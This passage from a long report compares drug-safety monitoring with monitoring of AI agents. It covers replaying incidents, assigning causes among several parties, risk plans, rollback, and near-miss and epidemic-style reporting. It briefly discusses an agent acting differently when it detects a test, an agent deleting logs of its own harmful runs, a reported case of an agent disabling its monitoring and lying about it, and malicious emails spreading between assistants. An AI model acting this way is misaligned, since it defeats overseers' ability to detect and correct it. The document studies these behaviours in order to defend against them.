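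Population data can at least give an average. With a relative risk of 1.92, about 48 of every 100 heart attacks and similar events among users are in excess of the normal number ((1.92 − 1) / 1.92 = 48%). Nothing identifies which 48, and the drug may also have brought forward some of the other 52.

In population studies, when harm appears some time after people take a drug, they may forget what they took or leave the study before it appears. If the harm has many causes, it is also hard to tell whether a small increase in its rate is due to the drug or to confounding.

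### Replaying an agent's run

With an agent, investigators can repeat Balendran and colleagues' versions of rechallenge and dechallenge many times without harming anyone again. They would proceed in four steps:

1. Pause the agent and copy its memory, settings and software versions before anything changes.
2. Rebuild the run in an isolated copy, using the logged messages and tool responses, so that no real order goes out.
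3. Replay the run unchanged many times, and count how often the harmful action recurs.
4. Change one component, replay the run the same number of times, restore the component and move on to the next.

Suppose on 12 May the kitchen firm's assistant ordered extractor fans from its favoured supplier for £1,900. A competitor had offered the same fans for £1,600 in an email the assistant opened that morning. Investigators replay the morning 50 times with the original memory file, and the assistant buys the fans at £1,900 in 12 of the replays. In 50 replays without the file, it does so once.

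The bad order occurred in 24% of replays with the file and 2% of replays without it. If the file made no difference, chance would produce a split this uneven only about once in 500 experiments. The file therefore almost certainly made the bad order more likely in the replayed situation, by between 9 and 36 percentage points. If the replays match the real morning, about 11 in 12 of the bad orders placed with the file would not have happened without it.

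The result doesn't show which notes mattered. Removing the whole file also removes delivery addresses and past prices, and shortens the model's input. Investigators could next delete only the praise for the supplier, or replace it with neutral text of the same length, which would work rather like a placebo.

It also does not show that the file was sufficient, because the assistant chose the cheaper fans in 38 of the 50 replays that included it. The single bad order without the file suggests that something else can also cause the same mistake. The 24% rate applies only to one morning's decision. To find out whether the assistant makes firms overpay in general, the developer would still need a population study, such as a staggered introduction.

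### Why a replay can fail

Models can respond differently to the same input, so replaying an incident once proves little. If an action recurs in 24% of replays, investigators need 11 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If it recurs once in 1,000 replays, they need about 3,000. Setting temperature, which controls randomness, to zero may not eliminate the variation. Ha and colleagues used that setting when they had AI models classify the same drug cases five times, and the answers still varied.

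The outside world may have changed since the original run. For example, the competitor's website may now show a different price. Using recorded responses avoids this problem only while the replayed agent does what the original did. If the replayed agent emails a third supplier that the original never contacted, the log contains no reply, so investigators have to invent one or stop the replay there.

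**Missing records.** Ezell and colleagues recommend recording the exact model version, temperature, random seed and state of each tool, such as the contents of a shopping cart. Some business customers have agreements that the developer will store no inputs or outputs by default, so investigators may have nothing to replay. Sidhu and colleagues say that existing memory systems for agents may not be traceable enough for an investigation. For example, the final version of an agent's notes file doesn't show when each note was added or what prompted it.

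If the model has been retired, repeating the same morning's work with a newer model shows whether the newer model makes the mistake, but not why the old one did. Changes to the surrounding software cause the same problem.

**Recognising a test.** A model might behave more carefully in a replay if details such as old dates or instant replies suggest that it is a test. Investigators could check for this by replaying a hundred ordinary purchases from the same weeks. In deployment, the assistant gave its favoured supplier 70% of orders. If it gives that supplier only 40% in the replay, the test conditions have probably changed its behaviour, and a failure to reproduce the bad order would not clear the assistant.

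### A framework for tracing causes

Replays test explanations, but investigators first need to think of some. Ezell and colleagues offer a framework for this, based on methods for investigating human error in fields such as aviation. It divides causes into three groups:

| Type of cause | What it includes | Possible causes of the fan order |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt, surrounding software | The software shows the model its supplier notes before every purchase |
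| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the available information | "A good price from people who deliver on time" doesn't explain how to weigh price against reliability |
| Cognitive errors | Failures of observation, understanding, decision-making or action | The assistant compared both offers and still chose the more expensive one |

Cognitive errors come last in the chain, and the other two groups help explain them. The term refers to visible mistakes and doesn't imply that an agent thinks like a person.

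Investigators can use the log to narrow down the type of error. If the assistant had never opened the competitor's email, the error would be one of observation. If it had opened the email but mistaken the fans for a different model, the error would be one of understanding. If it had chosen the competitor but sent the order to the wrong address, the error would be one of action. Suppose the log shows that it listed both prices and then wrote that the favoured supplier was "more dependable". That suggests an error of decision-making, but investigators should check the written reasoning against the replays because it can be misleading.

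The groups can overlap. The software that saves and displays the notes is a system factor, while the praise for the supplier is a contextual factor because it is information. Ezell and colleagues advise choosing the label that best helps to find a fix. The developer could change how the software uses notes, and the firm could delete the praise.

The paper applies the framework to EchoLeak but doesn't test whether different investigators using it would reach the same conclusions. The record of drug assessment suggests that they often wouldn't, especially when deciding whether an agent misunderstood something or made a poor choice.

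### When several parties contributed

Drug assessors already struggle when two medicines may have caused a reaction together. Mouton and colleagues' assessors complained that the Liverpool flowchart gave no instructions for such cases. An agent's action can easily have four or more contributors.

Suppose the firm, as the user, wrote the vague instruction about price and delivery. An IT contractor, as the deployer, set up the assistant and switched off its automatic price check to save time. The developer designed the notes file. The favoured supplier used its own AI sales agent, which had sent a warm message that morning about its perfect delivery record. Investigators change one of these at a time, with 50 replays each:

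| Change | Who could have made it | Bad orders in 50 replays |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 12 |
| Put price first in the instruction | User | 4 |
| Switch the price check back on | Deployer | 2 |
| Remove the memory file | Developer | 1 |
| Replace the sales message with a plain quote | Supplier | 3 |

The four changes prevent 8, 10, 11 and 9 of the 12 bad orders. These figures add up to 38 because most of the bad orders needed several conditions at once, and removing any one condition was enough to prevent them. The figures therefore shouldn't be used to assign each party a percentage of the blame. They don't establish a ranking either, since chance could easily explain such small differences.

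Changing one component at a time can also miss a cause. If the notes and the sales message were each enough to produce the bad order, removing only one would still leave the bad order, and both would look harmless. Investigators would have to remove both at once. Testing every combination of the four changes would take 16 sets of replays, or 800 replays in total, which may be practical for a short run but not for one that lasts for months.

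A party's responsibility depends on what it could have foreseen and what it had promised to do, as well as on what it caused. The contractor could protect this firm the same day by restoring the price check, while only the developer could change the notes for every customer. An incident report should therefore list all four contributions. Sidhu and colleagues note that the OECD's reporting framework lets reporters say whether an AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, but that there is no settled way to describe the contributions of several interacting systems.

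The evidence is also split among several parties. The firm has the instruction, the contractor has the settings, and each agent's developer has only that agent's logs. Replaying the assistant can therefore show that the sales agent's message influenced it, but not whether the sales agent had learned that such messages win orders.

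## Risk management plans and the power to act on a signal

After assessors conclude that a product probably causes a harm, someone has to decide what to do about it. In the European Union, drug companies have to prepare for that decision before the first sale. A company must submit a risk management plan when it applies for approval, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Risk management plans*. The plan lists the medicine's known risks, possible risks and gaps in knowledge, and the steps the company will take to study and reduce them.

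### What the plan contains

The European Medicines Agency's *Guidance on the format of the risk management plan (RMP)* (2018) gives companies a template with three main parts. The first, the *safety specification*, sorts concerns by the strength of the evidence. Mrs Keller's blood-pressure tablet might have these entries:

| Type of concern | When it applies | Entry for the tablet |
|---|---|---|
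| Identified risk | There is enough evidence that the medicine causes the harm | Fainting, which was more common than on placebo in a large trial |
| Potential risk | There is reason to suspect the medicine, but not enough to conclude that it is the cause | Liver injury, after fourteen reports that investigators could neither confirm nor dismiss |
| Missing information | Too few people of a certain kind have used the medicine, and their risks may differ | Use by people with severe kidney disease, whom the trials excluded |

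A lack of data counts as missing information only if the company has a reason to expect a different result, such as the fact that the drug leaves the body through the kidneys. The plan also leaves out risks too small to affect the balance of benefit and harm, such as temporary hair loss from a drug that treats a deadly cancer.

The second part, the *pharmacovigilance plan*, describes how the company will learn more about each concern. Ordinary reporting may be enough for a well-understood risk. Other concerns need a study, with a due date for the final report. Someone has to check those dates, because even the template's example has the protocol for a lupus study due a month after the study's final report.

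The third part covers *risk minimisation*. Routine measures include warnings in the leaflet, small packs and prescription-only sale. Additional measures include checklists for doctors and cards that patients carry in case of emergency. The strictest example in the template is a pregnancy prevention programme, in which a woman needs a negative pregnancy test to get the drug and receives at most 30 days' supply. Thalidomide is on sale again under programmes of this kind, mainly as a cancer treatment. For each additional measure, the company must say in advance how it will judge success.

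Companies update the plan as evidence arrives. They also send regulators periodic benefit-risk reports, normally every six months for the first two years on the EU market, yearly for the next two and every three years after that. These reports combine exposure data, new signals and evidence of benefit, so that regulators can weigh accumulating harms against the drug's benefits and how widely it is used. The European Medicines Agency's *eSubmission portal* (2026) announces a voluntary pilot, starting in February 2027, in which companies will fill in parts of the regulator's assessment report. This could save time, but it also lets companies draft part of the assessment of their own products.

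### How the plan for one drug changed

Natalizumab, a treatment for multiple sclerosis, went through most of these stages. The FDA approved it in November 2004. Three months later its makers suspended sales because trial patients had developed PML, a rare and often fatal brain infection. Doctors re-examined about 3,000 people who had taken the drug in trials, and researchers estimated the risk of PML at roughly 1 in 1,000 over 18 months.

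Many patients wanted the drug back despite that risk, and in June 2006 it returned to the US market under a compulsory programme. Only registered doctors and clinics could give it, every patient had to enrol, and staff asked about new symptoms before each infusion. PML had become an identified risk, but nobody yet knew how that risk changed with longer treatment or which patients were most vulnerable.

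Further cases let researchers answer much of that. By 2012 they had found three risk factors: antibodies to the virus that causes PML, more than two years of treatment, and earlier use of drugs that suppress the immune system. Patients with all three had a risk of about 11 in 1,000, compared with about 1 in 10,000 for those without the antibodies. A blood test could now help a doctor and patient decide whether to continue treatment. In 2016 European regulators advised more frequent brain scans for high-risk patients, to catch the infection before it caused symptoms.

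The first response was to stop all use of the drug, a crude measure taken because so little was known. Later measures let low-risk patients keep taking an effective drug. Developing those measures depended on continued use under close observation, so some patients developed PML while researchers were still learning who was at risk.

### Who decides, and what they can do

A company can stop selling a drug at any time, as Merck did with rofecoxib. If it won't, European regulators can act under *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001). In an emergency, a member state can immediately suspend a drug on its own territory, but it must tell the other states and the EU authorities by the next working day.

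A committee of drug-safety experts then has 60 days to recommend what the whole EU should do, and it must consider the drug's benefits. A second body has 30 days to respond. The European Commission makes the final decision for medicines with EU-wide approval. For other medicines, national governments can settle the matter if they all agree. Regulators can impose temporary measures during the assessment, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Referral procedures*.

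The committee can recommend that no further action is needed, or choose one or more measures of increasing severity. Most have a fairly close equivalent for an AI agent:

| Measure | Mrs Keller's tablet | The office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Change the label | Add liver injury to the leaflet | Warn customers that its notes may favour one supplier |
| Restrict use | Require regular blood tests | Require a person to approve orders over £500, instead of £2,000 |
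| Order a study | Compare liver injuries in health records | Switch off supplier notes for a random group of customers |
| Suspend | Stop sales until the study reports | Turn off purchasing but leave email running |
| Withdraw | End sales for good | Retire the product |

The United States requires special plans for far fewer drugs. Under a 2007 law, the FDA can demand a *risk evaluation and mitigation strategy*, or REMS, when it considers one necessary to ensure that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. Some REMS do little more than inform doctors or patients. Others control access to the drug, like the natalizumab programme, which became a REMS.

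Controls of this kind can also keep patients from a drug they need. Clozapine, which helps some people with schizophrenia when other drugs have failed, can cause a dangerous loss of white blood cells. For years US pharmacies could dispense it only if patients had regular blood tests and doctors submitted the results. In 2025 the FDA ended these requirements, concluding that they were no longer necessary and that removing them would improve access. The agency still recommends the blood tests.

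### Do these measures work?

Risk management plans are better at recording uncertainty than at removing it. *Risk management plans as a tool for proactive pharmacovigilance* (2014) followed the plans for 48 drugs in Europe. Five years after approval, companies had resolved only 20.7% of the original uncertainties and had added new ones at about the same rate, so the total hardly changed. A new entry can mean that someone noticed a problem, so this isn't necessarily a failure.

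Evidence on REMS is also discouraging. In 2013 the US health department's inspector general reviewed 49 of them and reported that the FDA considered only seven to have met all their goals. Nearly half of the companies' assessments lacked information the FDA had requested. The programmes may have prevented harm anyway, but nobody had the data to show it.

Warnings alone can fail even when the danger is well established. Valproate, an epilepsy drug, causes birth defects in about one in ten babies exposed to it in the womb. European regulators strengthened the warnings in 2014, but a later review found that many women still weren't getting the information in time. In 2018 the regulators added a pregnancy prevention programme.

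Withdrawal is more certain to end exposure, but it often comes late. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) reports a search for every medicine withdrawn for this reason in any country since 1950. The median time from the first published report of the reaction to the first withdrawal was six years, and a quarter of the drugs took 15 years or more. For drugs launched after 1960, the median was three years.

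First reports have come sooner after launch for newer drugs, but Onakpoya and colleagues found no consistent fall after 1960 in the time from report to withdrawal. Even the shorter intervals for recent drugs may be misleading, because a drug launched in 2005 could appear in the study only if it was withdrawn by 2014. Any slower withdrawals from that period are missing.

The study also covers only drugs that some country eventually withdrew, so it can't show how often regulators investigated a drug and rightly left it on sale. Nor can it show how much of each delay was needed for research. Still, it found large differences between countries. Only 43 of the 462 products were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 were withdrawn in only one country each. Either some countries kept dangerous drugs on sale or others withdrew useful ones, and probably both.

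### The cost of a false alarm

In 71% of the withdrawals, the best available evidence was case reports or something similarly weak. The share was 35% for drugs launched from 2000 to 2008, though that group contained only 26 products. Case reports were enough to reveal the harm thalidomide caused, but they can also lead to the withdrawal of a harmless drug.

Bendectin, a treatment for nausea in pregnancy, went on sale in the United States in 1956. Many women took it, and since about 3% of all babies have a birth defect, thousands of their babies had one. Some of the families sued. In 1983 the manufacturer stopped selling the drug, citing the cost of litigation and insurance, although the FDA had not found it unsafe.

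Large studies found no increase in birth defects among exposed babies, and the national rate of birth defects did not fall after the drug left the market. Hospital admissions for severe vomiting in pregnancy rose. American women had no approved drug for the condition for 30 years, until the FDA approved the same combination of ingredients under a new name in 2013. In the meantime, doctors could suggest taking the two ingredients separately.

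A false alarm is therefore a harm too, and a rule for acting on signals should count it. Let p be the probability that the suspicion is correct. Let H be the net harm that acting now would prevent if it is correct, and C the cost of acting if it is wrong. Acting now is better on average when

p × H > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + H)

If wrongly withdrawing a drug would do as much damage as wrongly leaving it on sale, regulators should act when they think the suspicion is more likely true than not. Weaker evidence is enough when patients have a good alternative, because wrongly withdrawing the drug would then do less damage.

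### Monitoring plans for AI in December 2026

Article 72 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a risk management plan for AI. It requires providers of high-risk systems to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing performance data throughout each system's lifetime. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists the duty as in force with a grace period, and the main high-risk rules start in December 2027.

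The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for these plans by February 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced this requirement with guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027. Companies may therefore have only three months to use the guidance before the first deadline.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes a separate monitoring measure for the most powerful models. The code is voluntary, but it helps companies meet mandatory duties. Companies that sign it must decide in advance which risks they will accept, mainly by setting levels of dangerous capability. They must also describe foreseeable conditions under which their case for a model's safety would no longer hold.

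Developers' own safety frameworks take a similar approach. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, tie safeguards to what a model can do, such as giving serious help to someone making a biological weapon. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but lets them choose most of the thresholds.

| Plan | List of missing information? | Method of analysis? | Threshold for action? |
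|---|---|---|---|
| EU drug plan | Yes | Yes, for each study | Criteria for judging additional measures, but no number that forces a withdrawal |
| AI Act, Article 72 | Not in the Act; the template could add one | No | No |
| Code of practice | No, but companies describe what would undermine their safety case | No | Yes, set by the company and mostly based on capabilities |
| Developers' frameworks | No common requirement | Chosen by the company | Yes, mostly based on capabilities |

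*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* points out that both instruments in the first two AI rows require companies to analyse data, but neither specifies a method. If two companies saw the same rise in complaints, one could compare it with the growth in use while the other looked only at the total.

Capability thresholds are useful for dangers that nobody should wait to observe before acting. They don't help the kitchen firm much, because an assistant can overpay for extractor fans without any dangerous capability. A threshold for that harm would have to be based on the results of using the assistant, such as the prices paid.

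European authorities can act on some systems. The 2026 amendments give the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over systems that a company builds on its own model, and those powers can include withdrawal or recall. But the office assistant isn't high-risk, and its main harm is financial, so the Act may offer no clear way to restrict it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) suggests that existing regulators could deal with some harms that adverse-event reports reveal, without new AI-specific powers. For example, a competition authority might investigate if thousands of assistants were steering orders to the same suppliers.

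### A plan for the office assistant

Nothing prevents the developer from writing a plan voluntarily. Suppose it has 1,000 customers, who together make 50,000 payments a week. A one-page version might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identified risk | Payments to the wrong account, normally 1 in 10,000 |
| Potential risk | Supplier notes cause firms to overpay |
| Missing information | Effects of notes more than six months old |
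| Routine monitoring | Customer complaints; a daily count of wrong payments |
| Study | Supplier notes stay off for 100 randomly chosen customers; monthly comparison of supply costs; final report after 13 months |
| Routine risk minimisation | A warning in the setup guide; no orders over £2,000 without approval |
| Additional measure | The assistant requests two competing quotes for orders over £500; success means receiving them for 80% of those orders within three months |
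| Trigger for rollback | Wrong payments under a new version cross the limit set by a sequential test |
| Rollback | All customers return to the previous version within four hours |
| Trigger for switching off notes | The 95% interval for the extra cost of using notes lies wholly above 2% |
| Decision-maker | A named safety officer, whom the sales department cannot overrule |
| Periodic report | Every three months: use by age of notes, harms, hours saved and open questions |

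The rollback trigger could use MaxSPRT. At the normal error rate, the developer would expect five wrong payments a week, or ten in the first two weeks of a new version. If surveillance were planned to end then, 11 errors by the end of the fourth working day, when 4 were expected, would trigger a rollback, but 10 would not. The test would usually miss a 50% increase in errors, so the developer might reasonably monitor for longer.

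For the second trigger, if changes in supply costs vary between firms with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the standard error of the difference between the 900 firms with notes and the 100 without is 10 × √(1/900 + 1/100), or about 1.05 points. The interval would lie wholly above 2% once the estimated extra cost reached about 4.1%. If the notes really added 5%, one comparison would reach that threshold about 80% of the time. If they added nothing, the estimate would have to be wrong by almost four standard errors to reach it, so repeated monthly checks would rarely cause a false alarm.

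The notes need their own trigger because returning to an earlier model would leave the notes file in place, and that model would read the same praise for the same supplier the next morning.

The developer should write down the triggers before launch because it will be under pressure later. A sales manager who has just promised the new version to a large customer can easily find reasons why 11 wrong payments might be bad luck. The developer can still change the plan, but it should record the reason and date, as drug companies do when they reclassify a risk.

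### Rollback and recall

A developer that runs an agent on its own servers can withdraw a faulty version much faster than a drug company can recall a tablet. It can switch every customer to an earlier version within hours, or disable one feature for a few customers while it investigates. OpenAI, for example, reversed the update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering within days of releasing it. In a drug recall, pharmacies have to return their stock, and some patients will keep taking the tablets they have at home.

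A rollback is quick and easy to reverse, so a false alarm costs less and the developer can act on weaker evidence. Suppose the notes cost each of the 1,000 customers £3,000 a month, while wrongly switching them off for a month would cost each customer £100 in lost convenience. Then H is £3 million and C is £100,000. Under the rule, the developer should act if the probability that the notes are to blame exceeds 100,000 / 3,100,000, or about 3%, a level of suspicion at which few regulators would withdraw an effective drug.

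But a rollback restores only the software. It doesn't recover money sent to the wrong account, retract a false message to the police or bring back suppliers who have stopped sending quotes. The earlier version may have a security weakness that the new one fixed. It may also no longer work with a customer's other programs, so the developer needs to test the rollback before each release.

The ability to act quickly also doesn't ensure that anyone will. The flattery in GPT-4o was public and embarrassing, which gave OpenAI a reason to fix it quickly. A developer has much less reason to hurry over a 6% overpayment that its customers haven't noticed, especially if they like the product.

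Open-weight models are the opposite case. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can remove the official copy and release a corrected version, but it can't delete the copies people have already downloaded. Unlike leftover tablets, which eventually run out, a downloaded model keeps working and its owner can copy it again. Someone who wants the model for a harmful purpose will ignore the recall.

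Open weights have some safety advantages. A customer who controls its own copy can refuse a bad update, and investigators can still test an old version years after the developer has stopped supporting it. But once the weights are published, the rule for acting on signals no longer helps the developer much, because it may have no effective action to take. The developer therefore needs stronger evidence of safety before release than it would for a model it could switch off.

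After release, authorities could still ask hosting sites to remove the model, or order companies that sell agents built on it to switch to another. Two measures could help the developer reach a kitchen firm that runs the assistant on its own server, but only if the firm wants to be reached. The developer could ask firms to register for safety notices when they download the model, and it could have the agent check for urgent warnings each morning before placing any orders.

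## Where AI agents differ from drugs

The case for monitoring AI agents in the way that medicine monitors drugs depends on five premises:

1. Testing before release misses some harms.
2. Those harms leave traces that someone can record.
3. Similar cases recur, so analysts can pool them.
4. Lessons from past cases hold for future use.
5. Someone can act before the damage is too great.

For a blood-pressure tablet, all five are usually true. For an agent, each is open to a serious objection.

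### Could better testing replace monitoring?

A developer can test an agent on a million simulated tasks without harming anyone and repeat the tests for the next version, whereas a drug company can't give its tablet to a million people before approval. If none of the million runs included a harmful action, the rule of three would put the 95% upper confidence limit on the risk at 3 in a million, which would seem to leave little for monitoring to find.

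But the rule assumes that the runs are independent. If they come in groups of similar runs, statisticians calculate how many independent runs they are worth:

effective number of runs = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here n is the number of runs, m is the number in each group, and ρ is the correlation within a group, from 0 for unrelated runs to 1 for identical ones. Suppose the million runs are variations on 1,000 scripts and ρ is 0.5. They then provide about as much information as 2,000 independent runs, and the upper limit rises to roughly 1 in 670. Running ten times as many variations on the same scripts would leave both figures almost unchanged. Only new scripts, which someone has to think of, would help.

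Deployed agents encounter situations that nobody scripted, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the risks keep changing as an agent adapts to new tasks. Gailmard and colleagues add that other companies modify general-purpose models after the original developer has tested them, and can accidentally weaken their safety features. Better testing would leave fewer harms to find after release, but the first premise is still the strongest of the five.

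### An agent can affect its own record

An AI agent may have access to the systems that record its actions, whereas a drug can't edit a patient's medical notes. Some sleeping pills leave patients with no memory of what they did at night, but a relative may still have seen it. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that an agent had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied doing so.

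Losing a few records can badly distort the results if the losses aren't random. Suppose an assistant completes a million runs in a month and discloses confidential information in 200 of them. If a technical fault deletes 100 logs at random, the logs of all 200 harmful runs will almost certainly survive. If the assistant instead deletes the logs of 100 of the harmful runs, the developer still has 99.99% of its logs but has lost the records of half the disclosures.

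The best protection against missing or altered log entries is a record that the agent can't change, such as a bank's list of the payments an AI assistant has made. If the bank lists 10,000 payments and the assistant's log lists 9,990, an investigator should start with the missing ten. The developer can also test the monitor every day with a harmless event that should trigger an alert, and treat a missing alert as an emergency.

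Independent records also protect against selective reporting by the developer. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary process for disclosing misaligned behaviour, along with six reports from the previous six months. This gives outsiders information they would otherwise lack, but the company still investigates its own models. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a proposal for monitoring advanced AI, would require evaluators to be financially independent of the companies they assess.

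### No dose and no approved use

To pool cases, analysts need to know which ones are alike. A drug's label helps by stating what the drug is for, who should take it and at what dose. It also helps assessors tell a side effect from an overdose. Most adults can safely take four grams of paracetamol a day, for example, but several times that amount can destroy the liver.

A general-purpose agent has no label listing its approved uses. In one morning it might order extractor fans, rewrite a spreadsheet and tell a customer whether a gas oven is safe to relight. Doctors also prescribe drugs for unapproved uses, but in that case a trained person makes the decision. An employee can give an agent an unfamiliar job in one sentence without realising that nobody has tested the agent for it.

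Agents also have no clear equivalent of a dose. Longer use gives an agent more opportunities to cause harm, but its permissions may matter more than how long it runs. An agent that can both read customers' files and send email can leak the files, while an agent with only one of those permissions can't. A set of 20 tools contains 190 possible pairs, and two agents that run for the same number of hours may have few pairs in common.

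What counts as normal behaviour varies with the user. *The Watchtower Imperative* gives the example of a sudden increase in session length, which may show healthy engagement in adults but emotional dependency in adolescents. It therefore recommends a separate baseline for each group.

One solution is to define the approved use for a product instead of a model. For example, the developer of the kitchen firm's office assistant could state that it is for purchasing and correspondence at small firms, with orders of up to £2,000. Analysts could then pool reports from customers who use it this way. Gailmard and colleagues similarly suggest sending reports to existing regulators where possible, so the FDA would receive those about medical AI. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, also prefers to govern AI through existing laws for each industry.

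A fault in a widely used model could cause three odd cases in each of ten industries, and no single regulator would see all 30. To address this, Gailmard and colleagues propose cross-references between agencies. People who use a general-purpose agent directly, without a specialised product, would still have no label to follow.

### Copies that fail together

Patients start a drug on different days and respond to it differently, so the first ten to fall ill can serve as a warning for the next thousand. Copies of an agent may all receive the same faulty update at once, with no earlier cases to warn of the problem.

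Suppose 1,000 firms use an assistant, and each has a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year. The average number of failures is the same whether the assistants fail independently or all at once, but the regulator would see very different things:

| | Independent failures | All fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per year | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of a year with no failures | About 1 in 23,000 | 99% |
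| Failures in a 1-in-100 bad year | About 18 | 1,000 |

If the assistants all fail together, the regulator has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures in ten years, so it would learn little about the danger from a clean record.

Ordinary software has already failed in this way. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 90 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand.

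Releasing an update to a few customers first lets developers find and fix problems before it reaches everyone else. This doesn't help if every copy has the same hidden weakness and something triggers it everywhere at once, such as a change of date or a malicious message on a popular website.

Similarity between copies also has an advantage, because one well-investigated case, if found early, can be more useful than a long series of drug reports. One patient's reaction to a second dose is a weak guide to how another patient would react. But if investigators show that a particular email makes one copy of an agent leak a file, other copies with the same settings will probably do the same. The developer can then fix all of them before most receive such an email.

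### Do old lessons apply to new agents?

Developers replace models quickly, so a lesson about one version may not apply to the next. A lesson can also stop applying while the agent stays the same, because people and other agents adapt to it. For example, if the office assistant stops trusting warm messages from suppliers, the suppliers' sales agents may find another kind of message that works. Most drugs don't have this problem, although antibiotics have a similar one because bacteria develop resistance to them.

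Even so, some lessons from drugs have remained useful after the drugs were withdrawn. Around the turn of the century, companies withdrew several medicines, including the allergy drug terfenadine, because the drugs could fatally disturb the heart's rhythm. Since 2005, an international guideline has called for testing most new drugs for this effect, including those that don't chemically resemble terfenadine.

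AI developers could likewise turn each incident into a test for later versions. After the visa-form episode, Anthropic could give every new model a practice form that fails to load and see whether it looks for the real form. The test should also include broken practice versions of other tasks, such as bank transfers, to check whether the model avoids the general mistake and not just this example of it.

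### A catastrophe gives no series of cases

Drug regulators learn from repeated, limited harms. A catastrophe caused by an AI agent might happen only once, and reversing an update afterwards would not undo the harm.

A clean record offers very little reassurance about catastrophes. If they happen at a constant average rate, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on that rate at about 3/T per year after T years without one. Three years without a catastrophe are therefore compatible with an average of one a year. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000 years, a regulator would need about 3,000 years of data without a catastrophe.

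*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) illustrates the danger with the space shuttle Challenger. Its nine successful flights contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings before the tenth launch, when it broke apart and killed its crew. Nine successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28% per launch.

Near misses can provide some of the missing data. On earlier shuttle flights, hot gas had damaged the seals in the booster rockets, so some engineers advised against launching Challenger in cold weather. Managers had the evidence but launched anyway. *The Watchtower Imperative* tries to avoid this kind of failure by escalating events according to severity, so that one grave near miss gets more attention than hundreds of trivial ones.

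Near misses can also show whether safeguards fail independently. Suppose an agent must get past three safeguards to cause a disaster, and each fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, all three will fail once in a million attempts. But if an agent that gets past the first has a 50% chance of getting past each of the others, the risk is 1 in 400. Records of agents that defeated one safeguard would help show which figure is closer to the true risk.

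Reporting near misses works only for sequences of events that someone has thought of or partly seen. Reports provide no warning of a disaster that has no recognisable near misses, so safeguards against it must be in place before release.

### What other industries offer

Aviation is better than medicine at collecting reports of near misses. Pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* explains that learning from errors and holding people accountable often require opposite designs, so few systems try to do both. The US aviation regulator also runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups, such as dispatchers, technicians and flight attendants. A similar system for AI could take confidential reports from a developer's engineers or from the contractor who switched off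 the kitchen firm's price check.

The same paper cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the regulator's databases. The typical figure for drug reactions is about 6%. But these collisions leave visible evidence and are nobody's fault, so confidential reporting alone probably wouldn't achieve such a high rate for AI. Pilots also have a strong personal reason to make flying safer, because they are on the plane.

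Transport also has independent boards that investigate the causes of serious accidents. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) recommends such a board for AI, which would use mandatory, voluntary and public reports. Dixon and Frase found that voluntary reporting in healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare.

Self-driving cars have a natural measure of exposure, miles driven, and a human benchmark, so regulators can compare their crashes per million miles with the rate for human drivers. An AI office assistant could have a human benchmark too. If it sends 1 payment in 10,000 to the wrong account and human clerks send 1 in 5,000, its error rate is half theirs, but a list of incidents would show only the assistant's errors. The comparison is less useful for failures that don't occur with human workers, such as a thousand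 firms making the same mistake on the same morning.

US medical-device manufacturers must report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again, even if nobody was hurt. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, whereas their reports on most drugs are voluntary. A similar duty would make sense for large companies that run AI agents, since they may notice a failure before the developer does. The FDA can also approve a plan for future changes to a medical device that uses AI, including how the manufacturer will test them. This approach suits frequently updated products better than drug rules do, because a drug's active ingredient stays the same.

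Some harms can spread from one AI agent to another, whereas a drug's side effects generally don't spread between patients. Epidemic surveillance deals with harms that spread. Suppose a malicious email makes an office assistant forward it to other assistants, and each affected assistant affects two more on average within an hour. After ten hours, the email will have affected about 2,000 assistants. A filter can stop the epidemic without blocking every message. If it blocks 60% of them, each affected assistant affects only 0.8 others on average, and an outbreak that starts with one assistant will typically die out after reaching about five.

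Epidemiologists also estimate how many cases have occurred but not yet been reported. If 40% of reports normally arrive within a week, 20 reports after one week suggest about 50 cases in total. Sidhu and colleagues note that forecasting is well established in epidemiology but still at an early stage for AI incidents.

Cybersecurity agencies already use something like this public-health approach. After the Morris worm spread through the early internet in 1988, the US government helped create a centre to coordinate warnings and research. More recently, according to Gailmard and colleagues, a pilot programme at CISA warned over 7,600 organisations about weaknesses in their systems. An AI regulator could also warn companies whose agents were vulnerable to a spreading attack, but it would need to know who runs those agents, and it often wouldn't know this for agents that use downloaded models.

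### Approval, monitoring or both?

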